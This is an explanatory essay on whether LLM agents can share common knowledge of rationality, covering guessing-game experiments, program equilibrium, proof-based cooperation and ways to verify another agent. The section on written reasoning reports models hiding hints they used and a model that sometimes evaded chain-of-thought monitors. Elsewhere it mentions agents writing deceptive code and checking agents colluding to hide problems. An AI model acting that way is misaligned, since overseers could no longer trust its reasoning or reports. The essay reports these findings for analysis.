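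Agents can also interpret the same post differently. In the groups that mixed models, for example, some agents seemed to treat announcements as commitments. Xie and colleagues argue that developers have focused on what agents share and neglected which convention the agents should follow. One agent may be dividing up the work while another expects a debate, and either approach would be fine if everyone followed it. More messages do not necessarily help, because the agents may interpret those differently too.

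How much an agent can learn from a message depends on what it knows about the sender's strategy. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) illustrates this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. If Ben knows Ana's strategy, he can infer something about the cards from her move. If Ana also knows that he knows it, she can safely make a move that relies on him drawing that inference. The paper also proves that common knowledge of strategies is necessary for a group to solve the consensus problem, in which all members must agree on one of two values.

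Common p-belief can specify how reliable a transcript has to be for A and E. Suppose each agent has a 0.99 chance of receiving a post, a 0.95 chance of still having it in context when it matters, and a 0.9 chance of reading it as the sender intended. If these chances are independent and both companies have published them, an agent that has understood the post can be about 85% sure that the other has too. That exceeds the 3/4 that the running example requires, but leaves little room for doubts about honesty. If a post raises the probability that its sender is rational only to 0.82, as in the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, the combined probability falls to about 0.69. A and E might still choose d and a, but common p-belief would no longer guarantee it.

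The companies can raise some of these figures before the agents meet. Halpern and Moses note that members of a community can have common knowledge because they belong to it, as licensed drivers have common knowledge of what a red light means. They say the equivalent for computers is information built in beforehand. Two companies could agree on a protocol under which each agent keeps all posts in context, uses the same definition of "I am rational", and is told that the other works under the same rules.

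### A proposed test for groups of LLM agents

Tianqi Song and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether LLM agents treat shared posts as common knowledge, in *ToM4AI 2026*, a volume of workshop papers edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). Several agents would explore a grid, work out the color of a key and unlock a door at the same moment. They could communicate only through a transcript visible to all of them.

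The group would count as having approximate common knowledge of a fact if, within a short time, the agents' beliefs about the fact and about each other's beliefs agreed, the agents acknowledged this to each other with messages such as "I know that you know", and no agent revised its belief for at least three turns. One set of groups would chat freely. Agents in a second set would receive prompts to state their own beliefs, and agents in a third would receive prompts to state their own beliefs, what the others believe, and whether they know that the others know.

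Song and colleagues predict that the last kind of prompt will work best, with at least 90% agreement in beliefs. Their paper proposes the experiment but reports no results.

A weakness of the design is that the researchers would count the agents' acknowledgments, even though the prompts they expect to work best instruct the agents to write them. An agent can write "I know that you know" because it was instructed to, without ever using that knowledge to choose an action. The criteria also cover only beliefs about beliefs, while the last step of the running example needs one more level.

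A more direct test would vary who has seen a post and observe what the agents do. For example, the researchers could remove E's post from A's context and tell E about the removal in only some trials. If E reasons about what A knows, it should be more willing to play b when it learns that A never saw the post, since A might then still play f. If E chose the same way whether or not it was told, its acknowledgments in the transcript would be poor evidence of common knowledge.

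## How many steps of elimination AI agents carry out

Suppose A believes E's posts, and each agent knows that the other has received them. When E announces that it is rational, A still has to work out from the payoff table that it should drop row f, and then work out what E will have concluded about A. Epistemic models assume logically omniscient agents, who don't need to do this work. Real agents may stop before completing the four rounds that the running example takes.

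### Guessing two thirds of the average

Researchers often use a guessing game to measure how many steps of elimination a player carries out. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. The average can't be above 100, so the target can't be above 66.7, and no higher guess makes sense. If everyone sees this, the average can't be above 66.7, so the target can't be above 44.4. Each round of elimination lowers the limit by a third. It takes twelve rounds to bring the limit below 1, and only 0 survives every round.

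Level-k reasoning is a model of players who stop after a few steps. A level-0 player doesn't reason about the others, and its guesses average 50. A level-1 player guesses about 33.3, the best reply to level 0. A level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and so on.

| Rounds or levels | Highest number left by elimination | Level-k guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 44.4 | 22.2 |
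| 3 | 29.6 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 19.8 | 9.9 |
| 12 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Elimination leaves a range of numbers, whereas a level-k player picks a single one. A level-2 player's guess of 22.2 therefore survives three rounds of elimination.

When the prize goes to the closest guess, 90 is only weakly dominated by 66.7, because both guesses win nothing if another player hits the target exactly. Common knowledge of rationality does not guarantee that players will eliminate weakly dominated strategies, as the safe-or-risky game showed. This problem would disappear if each player instead paid a penalty for the distance between its guess and two thirds of the others' average, because 90 would then always cost more than 66.7. Most experiments nevertheless offer a prize for the closest guess.

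### How far people get

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran the game with groups of 15 to 18 people and a prize of about $13. In the sessions where the target was two thirds of the average, the average first guess was 36.7. Nobody guessed 0, and one person in ten guessed above 67. Almost half of the guesses were close to 33 or 22, as if these players had started from 50 and taken one or two steps. Two thirds of 36.7 is about 24, so anyone who had carried the elimination through to 0 would have lost.

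When the same groups repeated the game, their guesses fell, but the most common depth of reasoning stayed at two steps, now counted from the previous round's average. Nagel attributes the fall to experience, much as in fictitious play, rather than to deeper reasoning.

Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher‐Order Rationality*, measured depth with games in which each player's payoff depends on the next player's choice. She classified 93% of her subjects as rational and 71% as rational and believing that others are rational. A further level of belief about the others' rationality brought the share down to 44%, and one more level brought it down to 22%. In the running example, E needs the beliefs that 44% of these people had in order to drop b, and A needs the beliefs that 22% had in order to drop e. In a random pair of her subjects, both would therefore have what they need only about one time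 in ten. (More pairs might end up at (d, a) by luck or for other reasons.)

### Chains of up to ten steps

The most informative test of LLMs' depth of reasoning so far is in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, August 2026). Zhang and Sarkar wanted games in which every level of reasoning up to 10 leads to a different action. Many familiar games don't meet this requirement. For example, if two players are dividing a pool of items and each responds to the other's claim by claiming whatever is left, a level-2 player makes the same claim as a level-0 player.

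One of their games adapts the money request game, in which two players each ask for an amount of money and receive it. In the new version, each player asks for between 50 and 70 and gets a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly 2 less than the other player, or 8 for asking for exactly 1 less. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68, and so on down to 50 at level 10.

A model could get this right by continuing the pattern, so Zhang and Sarkar also built a game for five players in a ring. Each player names a number from 1 to 20 and receives that amount, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 below the left neighbour's number and 3 if it is exactly 7 above the right neighbour's. The levels now run 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13. When both neighbours name 11, naming 8 earns 18 (8 + 10), but naming 18 earns 21 (18 + 3), so a model that just kept subtracting 3 would go wrong at the fourth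 step.

The other two games were an auction in which everyone pays their own bid and a bargaining game in which two players demand shares of 20. The researchers tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro. In one condition, they told the model how deeply its opponent reasons. In the other, the model saw 30 of the opponent's past moves, with some randomness in them, and had to infer the level. The table gives the range across the four models for how often they chose exactly the right action:

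| Game | Told the opponent's level | Inferring it from past moves |
|---|---|---|
| Money request | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| All-pay auction | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Bargaining | 49–88% | 1–3% |
| Five-player ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score in every game when it knew the opponent's level, mostly because it played one level too low against the deeper opponents. It usually worked out each best reply correctly but stopped too early. Its errors began roughly where the researchers switched from describing the opponent in words to giving its level as a number. Sonnet may have played at the stated level instead of one above it, which would be a misreading of the prompt more than a limit on how many steps it can carry out.

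The other three models were right 71% to 93% of the time, including on chains much longer than the running example needs. So at least some LLM agents can carry out enough steps once they know how their opponent reasons. But they still make mistakes, and an error of one step can sharply reduce an agent's payoff. If E has reasoned all the way to choosing a, but A stopped after eliminating f, A might still choose e and get nothing.

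Inferring the opponent's level was much harder in three of the four games. Against a level-0 opponent, where one best reply was enough, the models often identified the opponent correctly in their written reasoning but then reasoned several steps too far. Against the highest-level opponent, they usually recognised the level but chose the level-0 action in 64 of 80 trials.

All four models did better in trials where their written reasoning mentioned that the opponent was thinking about their own choice. Sonnet's accuracy was 40% in those trials and 19% in the rest. This is only a correlation, and Sonnet mentioned this in just 6% of trials.

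Newer models seem to have a similar weakness. *GENSTRAT* (2026) compares models, including GPT-6 Astra, on 50 card games played for chips. The strongest models' lead over the weakest was smaller in games that reward modelling the opponent. Frontier models fully exploited an opponent's strategy only when the researchers told them what that strategy was.

### What a single guess can hide

A model that guesses 0 in the original game may be recalling the answer rather than reasoning deeply, because the game and its solution are in many textbooks. In one 2025 study, discussed below, GPT-4.1 nano typically guessed 0 even when it was told in the prompt that its opponents were human, a guess that would have lost every time against people like Nagel's subjects.

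Other guesses can also mislead about how many steps a model carried out. In the June 2026 working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each model kept returning to one or two numbers, whereas people's guesses are spread out. Teo concludes that a model retrieves a level of reasoning that its training has tied to the type of game, and that larger models generally retrieve higher levels.

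The largest model fits this account badly because it guessed 44.44 at every setting for randomness, which is not a level-k guess. That number is two thirds of two thirds of 100, the upper limit after two rounds of elimination. Perhaps the model went through those two rounds and then chose the highest number left, although that is a good guess only if everyone else guesses about 66.7.

A low guess alone is weak evidence that a model reasoned through many steps. When Teo compressed the model with 3 billion parameters to four bits per parameter, it guessed about 0.91, which would imply roughly ten levels of reasoning. It guessed about 44.5 at eight bits and about 39 at full precision. Compression is unlikely to have added eight or nine steps of reasoning, so the low guess probably had another cause.

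One way to keep models from repeating memorised answers is to use less familiar games. In the original money request game, two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20, and a player who asks for exactly 1 less than the other gets a large bonus. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) used it because models were less likely to have memorised it than the guessing game. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that it also has no equilibrium in which each player names a definite number, so there is no single textbook answer. But tests become familiar as researchers use them. Zhang and Sarkar changed the numbers in this game partly so that its published solution would no longer be right. They also cite work from 2026 in which models did much worse on randomly generated payoff tables, and work from the same year in which models kept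 using a known game's standard strategy after the payoffs had changed.

A small change to the guessing game would make a model that recites 0 fail, without making the game harder for one that works through the rounds. Suppose the target is 10 more than two thirds of the average. It must then lie between 10 and 76.7. If everyone sees this, it must lie between 16.7 and 61.1, then between 21.1 and 50.7, and further rounds narrow the range towards 30.

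### What models expect of other players

Guessing 0 is a bad choice against people who won't guess 0, so a high guess doesn't necessarily show shallow reasoning. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) gave 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the two-thirds game in October 2025, 50 times in each of three versions. The versions differed only in whether the prompt described the other players as humans, other AI models, or "AI models like you".

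Of the 28 models, 21, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, guessed clearly lower against AI models than against humans. The typical guess in this group was 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI, and 12 of the 21 had medians of about 20 and exactly 0, respectively. The remaining seven models, mostly older or smaller, showed no clear difference or an inconsistent one. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, had a median of 50 in all three versions.

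Taken alone, the guesses of 20 would place these models between level 2 and level 3. Most of the models gave lower answers when the prompt changed the opponents, so their guesses against humans were not the limit of what they could do. The guesses against humans were also sensible, because the target in Nagel's sessions was about 24.

Kim interprets the difference as self-awareness and concludes that the models rank themselves above other AIs, and other AIs above humans. The evidence that they rank other AIs above humans is much stronger than the evidence that they rank themselves above other AIs. The average guess fell from 19.0 against humans to 5.4 against other AI models, but only to 3.7 against "AI models like you", and twelve models were already at 0 and could not go lower. Similarity also gives the models no reason to guess 0, because players who all make the same guess tie, whatever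 the guess is. A simpler explanation is that the models expect AIs to be rational, or at least to know the standard answer.

That expectation was too generous. Kim's figures imply that if all 28 models had played one another, the average guess would have been roughly 9 and the target roughly 6. The models that guessed 0 behaved as if rationality were common knowledge among AI models, and they would have lost to a model that allowed for a few weaker players. Kim's paper calls the opponents "AI models" in the prompts it prints but "advanced AI models" in the results. If the prompts had used the second wording, it would have hinted to the models that their opponents were rational.

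*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in the two-thirds game against real people's guesses recorded on MobLab, a platform for economic experiments. The best model won 17% of sessions. In a group of six equally good players, each would win about that often, so the result is impressive only if the groups were larger. Across the benchmark's other tasks, general-purpose models predicted the average person fairly well but underestimated how much people differ. That matters more to A than to someone guessing the average of a crowd, because A faces only one opponent, who may be unusual.

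An agent can also misjudge the others if it sees an unrepresentative sample of them. Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues (2026), in *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning*, model players who judge a population from a leaderboard or a feed that mostly shows them others who reason almost as deeply as they do. A number p between 0 and 1 measures how representative this sample is, with 1 meaning fully representative. In a standard model of how depth varies in a population, players act as if the average depth were 1/p times its true value. If the true average is 1.5 steps and p is one half, they act as if it were 3. In the guessing game, the deepest reasoners can then guess too low and lose to moderate ones. A could make the same mistake if it learned about agents like E from a leaderboard of the best models.

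### Reasoning or following a trend

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, asked whether agents that improve over several rounds are reasoning better or only following trends. In their study of September 2026, 50 agents decide whether to join a project at an announced cost. Each agent has its own private value for the project, between 0 and 49. If N agents join, a participant receives

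$$\text{value} + \beta N - \text{cost}$$

and an agent that stays out receives nothing. The larger β is, the more an agent's decision depends on what it expects of the others.

This game resembles the guessing game. An agent should join if its value is above some cutoff, and its best cutoff depends on the others' cutoff c:

$$\text{best cutoff} = \text{cost} - \beta\,(50 - c)$$

At first, c could be anywhere from 0 to 49. The best cutoff then lies in a range β times as wide, and each further round of elimination multiplies the width by β again. Narrowing the range to less than 1 takes three rounds when β is 0.25 and fourteen when β is 0.75.

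Without any history, GPT-5 agents missed the equilibrium number of participants by 6.7 when β was 0.25 and by 14.0 when it was 0.75. The same depth of reasoning could produce both errors, because the same few rounds of elimination leave a much wider range when β is large.

The researchers then let the agents see earlier rounds, using the same six costs in different orders. When costs rose steadily, three rounds of history cut the error to 0.8 for the smaller β and 5.6 for the larger. When costs jumped up and down in an order the researchers call "converging", the errors were 7.3 and 14.2, about the same as without history. In equilibrium the right decision depends only on the current cost, so the order should not matter. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents were mostly extrapolating trends.

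Their own figures make this less convincing. In another irregular order, "diverging", the errors with three rounds of history were only 3.3 and 8.8, although there was no steady trend to follow either. Agents that saw no history can't know the order of the costs, yet with β at 0.25 their error ranged from 6.2 to 17.2 depending on the order. So runs seem to differ a lot for reasons unrelated to history.

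The argument also assumes that a good reasoner would ignore history, which is right if rationality is common knowledge, because the agent can then work out what the others will do. But an agent that doubts the others' rationality should look at how many joined before, and its decisions would improve as it learned. This experiment therefore can't distinguish a weak reasoner from a strong one that doubts its partners.

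### Telling limited depth from low trust

In most of the experiments with people and models, a player's choice gives only a lower bound on her ability. Chen, Fong and Lin (2023) explain in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control* that someone who can take many steps will stop after k steps if she thinks the others stop after k minus 1. Announcements might help A or E if it can follow the steps but doubts its partner, but they won't help if it can't follow the steps.

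Chen and colleagues removed the doubt about other players' rationality by having people play against computers and telling them that the computers were fully rational. The same people also played against choices that other people had made. They reasoned more deeply against the computers, so part of the apparent limit on depth in ordinary experiments comes from low trust in other players' rationality. Ability also limits depth. Chen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jin in which about half of the people at the middle levels were unable to reason further.

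The same design would be easy to use with LLM agents. A researcher could tell A that E is a program that removes dominated strategies until none are left. If A believed this and still picked e or f, doubts about E would not explain the choice. Zhang and Sarkar similarly stated the opponent's level in their prompts, so their results are better evidence about depth than guesses in the ordinary game are.

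Chen and colleagues also describe a method in which one person plays both sides and collects both payoffs, so there is nobody to distrust. It works only if the solution is also the best joint outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, such a player would cooperate on both sides, even though the solution is to defect. In the running example, the player would get a total of 5 from either (d, a) or (f, b), so their choice would reveal little.

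Kneeland used ring games, which test depth in a different way. The first player's payoff depends on the second player's choice, the second's on the third's, and so on, until the last player's depends on the first's. The last player, however, has a strictly dominant strategy. The agents choosing file formats were playing almost a ring game, since Cleo's wanted to match Ben's and Ben's wanted to match Ana's. They would form a ring if Ana's agent also gained a little from matching Cleo's, but never enough to change its choice.

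Now suppose a researcher changes only the payoffs of Ana's agent, so that it prefers the old format. If Cleo's agent, whose payoffs are unchanged, also switches to the old format, it can't be reciting a fixed answer and has probably traced the change through Ben's agent. If it doesn't switch, the researcher can repeat the test after telling it that the other two agents always reply correctly. If it then switches, that would suggest it had too little trust in the other agents. If it still doesn't switch, that would suggest it reasons through too few steps.

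*Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* (2023) tested early models on a ring game and concluded that they did not carry out the necessary steps on their own. This result may not carry over to other games. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2020), in *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games*, warn that a game's structure can affect the measured depth of reasoning. Chen and colleagues report that in an earlier version of that work, people's levels in ring games and guessing games had a correlation of only 0.10. The layout of a ring may itself lead players from one step to the next, unlike an ordinary payoff table.

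None of these experiments lets the opponent announce its own rationality. One could measure the effect of such a post with a test that needs very little depth. Let A's payoff at (f, c) in the running example be x instead of 2, and suppose A thinks E will play c with probability q and a otherwise. A expects 2 − q from d and xq from f, so it should switch from d to f when x is large enough that

$$q > \frac{2}{1+x}$$

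A researcher could estimate q, the probability A assigns to E making the most basic mistake, by raising x until A switches. If A starts with a probability of 0.3 for c, it should switch when x passes about 5.7. If a post from E lowers that probability to 0.18, as in the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, A should not switch until x is about 10. If A switches at the same point with and without the post, the post has not changed A's estimate of q.

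## Whether checking an agent's reasoning can replace its word

A person who claims to be rational can offer little evidence beyond her word and her past behaviour. But E is software, so A's company might be able to inspect the program and predict what it will do. If that worked, A wouldn't need to believe E's posts. Most of the theory on this concerns short programs that read each other's code before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma.

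### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a setting in which each player submits a program instead of an action. A computer runs the programs, each of which can read the others' text, and their outputs are the players' actions. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only their own program.

For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tennenholtz has both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With van Benthem's payoffs, A and E then get 2 each. If E's company submits any other program, A's program defects and E gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even in a single round, where one announcement of rationality would have ruled it out.

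A's program has checked that E's program will cooperate, not that it is rational, since cooperating is still a strictly dominated action. The companies now make the rational choice, and they are playing a different game when they choose programs.

Tennenholtz also proves that programs can sustain any combination of strategies that gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold it to. In the running example, E can hold A to 4/3 by playing a with probability 1/3 and c with probability 2/3. A can hold E to 1.6 by playing e with probability 0.6 and f with probability 0.4. Both get 2 at (d, b), so a pair of programs could sustain that outcome, even though elimination rules out b and (d, a) would give E 3 without lowering A's payoff. Each program deters the other with a threat, and E's threat is to play mostly c, the strictly dominated column. A could predict E perfectly by reading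 the code and still have no reason to think that E's program plays the game well.

Comparing texts is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that changing a single comment in one of the programs would make the other defect. Programs written separately by two companies would not match.

A could instead run E's program to see what it does. But if E's program also runs A's, which runs E's again, neither finishes. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise runs the other program and copies its action. Each layer of simulation then has some chance of being the last. With van Benthem's payoffs, two such programs are in equilibrium if the probability of cooperating outright is below one half. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based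 Program Equilibria* that programs of this kind are less brittle because they respond in the same way to any two programs that act the same.

### Cooperating on a proof

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, use proof instead of simulation. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard formal system for whole numbers that can also be used to reason about programs. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

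Suppose A and E both run FairBot. A cooperates if it proves that E will, and E cooperates if it proves that A will. It seems that A would have to prove that E will prove that A will prove something, and so on without end. Mutual defection also looks consistent with the code. But the two programs always cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955:

> If a formal system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can prove P.

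Let P be the statement "A and E both cooperate". If P has a proof, each program can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true. The proof system can prove this implication from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P itself, so each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

The regress never starts because a single sentence about its own provability takes the place of the endless series. Applied to A and E, Löb's argument runs:

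1. Logicians can construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then A and E both cooperate".
2. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has one. Together with L, this gives a proof that A and E both cooperate.
3. If there is such a proof, A and E find it and cooperate. So if L has a proof, both cooperate.
4. Step 3 is equivalent to L, so L now has a proof.
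5. By step 3 again, A and E both cooperate.

The whole argument is a finite text, and each program only has to find such a text. The same argument doesn't lead the programs to defect, because neither searches for a proof of defection. The programs can also be written in different programming languages, which solves the problem with comparing their texts.

FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could have gotten 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

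A real program has to stop searching for proofs at some point. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study programs that look only for proofs of up to k characters. DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is a version of FairBot with this limit. CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. If k is 10, CUPOD cooperates even with a program that always defects, because the proof that it defects is longer than ten characters, but if k is a billion, CUPOD finds the proof and defects.

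Two copies of CUPOD with a high enough limit defect against each other, even though CUPOD looks like the more generous program. Each searches for a proof of defection, and Löb's theorem guarantees that there is one to find. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues confirmed this with computer-checked proofs in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). They also showed that when DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, so the two must choose opposite actions, and DUPOC never cooperates with a defector. Critch and colleagues had listed this as an open problem even though each program is only about five lines long, so A's company could easily misjudge a real agent even after reading all of its code.

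### How well language models read each other's strategies

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models the code of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed the comments and disguised the programs' names, and 84% of the time when they scrambled every name in the code. Models did worse on programs that used randomness.

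That accuracy would be enough for the running example, where A and E need to be more than 75% sure of each other. But A's task would be harder, because E's choice may depend on what E's program finds in A's program. Also, nobody had written the 239 programs to mislead a reader. In a second experiment, agents wrote programs to play each other and revised them over ten rounds. Agents told to deceive sometimes wrote code designed mainly to mislead, though they didn't do much better than their opponents.

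*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaced code with strategies in plain English. One player decides whether to share a sum of money after seeing the other's strategy, and a language model decides what the strategy implies. Under the Mirror strategy, a player shares if and only if the other would share with it. When both players use Mirror, sharing and refusing are both consistent, and no finite chain of reasoning settles which they should do. Claude Opus 4.6, the model that judged the tournament, ruled that they share.

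In Glass's tournament, the judge also carries out the strategies, so no player can publish one strategy and follow another. A and E have no such judge, so if E posted its strategy in plain English, the post would be cheap talk again unless something forced E to follow it.

### Three things a check might establish

A's company would want to know three things about E: which program is running, whether E's choice came from that program, and whether the program reasons well. Existing technology can help with the first two.

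Attested hardware can show which program is running. Some processors compute a short fingerprint of the software loaded into a protected area and sign it with a secret key built into the chip. A's company can compare the fingerprint with that of a program it has examined. For an LLM agent, the fingerprint has to cover the model's weights (the numbers set in training), the prompt and the surrounding software, since a change to any of them could change E's choice. The key must also stay secret. Researchers with physical access to such chips have extracted keys, and E's company would have that access if it ran E on its own machines, so running E in a neutral data centre would be safer.

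A cryptographic proof of inference can show that an output came from a particular model. E's company first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them. After E has chosen, the company computes a proof that these weights turn this input into this output. A can check the proof without learning the weights. Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model, so this method suits a single important decision better than a long conversation. Attested hardware can sign outputs with much less computation. With either method, E's company could still run the model many times and submit the answer it liked best, unless the protocol fixes any randomness in advance.

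Neither technology shows that the program is rational. If E's weights produce column c, a valid proof of inference shows only that E made this mistake. One can analyse FairBot because its whole decision rule fits into a few lines, but a large neural network has billions of weights, none labelled as a belief about A or a comparison between columns a and c. Rationality depends on what E believes, so an inspector would first have to find E's beliefs in the network. An opponent might also design its program to defeat inspection. Glass considers formal verification of such programs hopeless in practice.

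A's company could instead test E on thousands of games, but Duclaux and colleagues prove a result that limits what this can achieve. If each player can make its program do anything in the actual game without changing what the other player observes about it, then program equilibria in which nobody randomises have exactly the same outcomes as the original game's Nash equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Tests allow such hidden changes if a program can tell them apart from the real game, because it can then behave well in the tests and differently afterwards. In the researchers' simulations with eight programs, however, cooperation generally increased with how much the programs could learn about each other.

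The companies could also avoid verifying the networks by each putting a short conventional program between its agent and the game. This filter would carry out the iterated elimination and reject any action that doesn't survive. An auditor could check the filter's code, and attested hardware could show that it is running. A would then know that E can't play b or c, however badly E's network reasons. This would solve the running example, but it wouldn't help in Battle of the Sexes, where elimination removes no actions.

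### Whether written reasoning shows what drives a choice

Many LLM agents write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It is much easier to read than the model's weights. If E's chain of thought correctly compares columns a and c, that looks like evidence that E is rational, and attested hardware could show that E's model produced the text. A would still need to know whether that reasoning led to E's choice.

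A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, often does not fully explain its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that year that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

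OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI adds that most of this evidence comes from tests in which the model was told to evade monitors, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. The results show that a clean chain of thought is weaker evidence with Astra than with Sol, but not that Astra usually misreports its reasoning.

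Monitoring may become harder still. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so more of the work can happen without written text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further, until nobody could follow the models' reasoning.

A would be in a worse position than OpenAI's monitors because it would see only the text that E's company released, and E might know that A would read it. E could write a flawless comparison of the columns and then choose on other grounds, so A would have the same reasons to doubt the text as to doubt a post.

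A may also misjudge E's reasoning even when E reports it honestly. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, found that models consistently rated themselves as highly similar to another model when asked to compare the two by reading its chain of thought. A might therefore wrongly assume that E reasons like A.

An auditor with access to E could test whether its written steps affect its choice, for example by reversing its conclusion about column c and letting it continue from the altered text. If the choice never changes, that step probably had little influence. A change would be evidence that the step influences E's choice in this game, though perhaps not in others.

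### Copies of one model

The two companies may have built A and E on the same model. A could then consider what it would do in E's place and treat the answer as some evidence about E. Kundu and colleagues note that exact copies would also need the same prompt, surrounding software and numerical precision. Agents working for rival companies will at least have different prompts.

The researchers told nine models how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%, before a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine cooperated more as the stated similarity rose, from never at 0% to always at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher levels.

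A can justify cooperating with its copy, E, if it thinks E is likely enough to match its choice. Suppose A thinks E will cooperate with probability s if A cooperates, and will defect if A defects. With van Benthem's payoffs, A expects 2s from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it should cooperate if s is above one half. Philosophers disagree about this argument. It works under evidential decision theory, because A's choice is evidence about what E will do, but not under causal decision theory, because A's choice has no effect on E's. Eliminating dominated strategies fits the causal view, since it compares A's actions while holding E's action fixed.

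Some of the models' cooperation had a poor basis, since Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to similarity scores that were random noise.

Shared weights are a reason to expect two agents to reason alike, even if they reason badly. If the model tends to misread payoff tables, both copies may misread this one, so their agreement wouldn't show that either had read it correctly. If A realises that it would choose c in E's place, it should play f, but only because it has predicted that E will make a mistake.

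Knowing that the other player is a copy can also do harm. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that this knowledge helped models in games where both players gain by making the same choice. In games like Chicken, where the players need to choose differently, it gave them no way to do so and could push both towards the same action. In the running example, A and E choose from different lists, so A can't assume that E will do what A does. A has to work out what the model would do with E's payoffs.

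### When no check is possible

If A can't inspect E, it can still look at E's record. *CoopEval* (2026) tests a reputation system in which LLM agents meet new partners each round and see those partners' past interactions. A record gives A better evidence about E but doesn't change the payoffs of the present game. It is useful only if it belongs to the program A is about to face. Companies often update their models, so a fingerprint from attested hardware could help A check this, even if nobody can interpret the weights.

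A penalty changes the game's payoffs. Suppose E's company deposits money with a third party and gets it back only if E plays column a. Column b does better than column a only in row f, where its payoff is 3 higher, so a deposit worth more than 3 makes column a strictly dominant. Elimination then takes two rounds instead of four. A needs to know that E is rational and that the deposit is real, but E no longer needs to know anything about A.

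Penalties can also make cooperation rational by changing the payoffs, without changing how the agents reason. In van Benthem's Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting always yields 1 more than cooperating. If defecting carries a penalty of more than 1 for both agents, cooperation becomes strictly dominant, and announcing rationality leaves only mutual cooperation.

If E can make an enforceable commitment, A doesn't even need to know that E is rational. E could irrevocably submit column a to a third party, which would then show it to A. A's best reply is d, whatever E's reasoning was. Legal contracts often make such commitments conditional. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes a contract as an agreement that each side commits to honour on condition that the other does too.

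The result may be bad for outsiders. The same paper gives the example of sellers who promise to match their competitors' prices, which can make charging the monopoly price a dominant strategy for all of them. Duclaux and colleagues similarly worry that AI agents meant to check one another's work might instead cooperate to hide problems.

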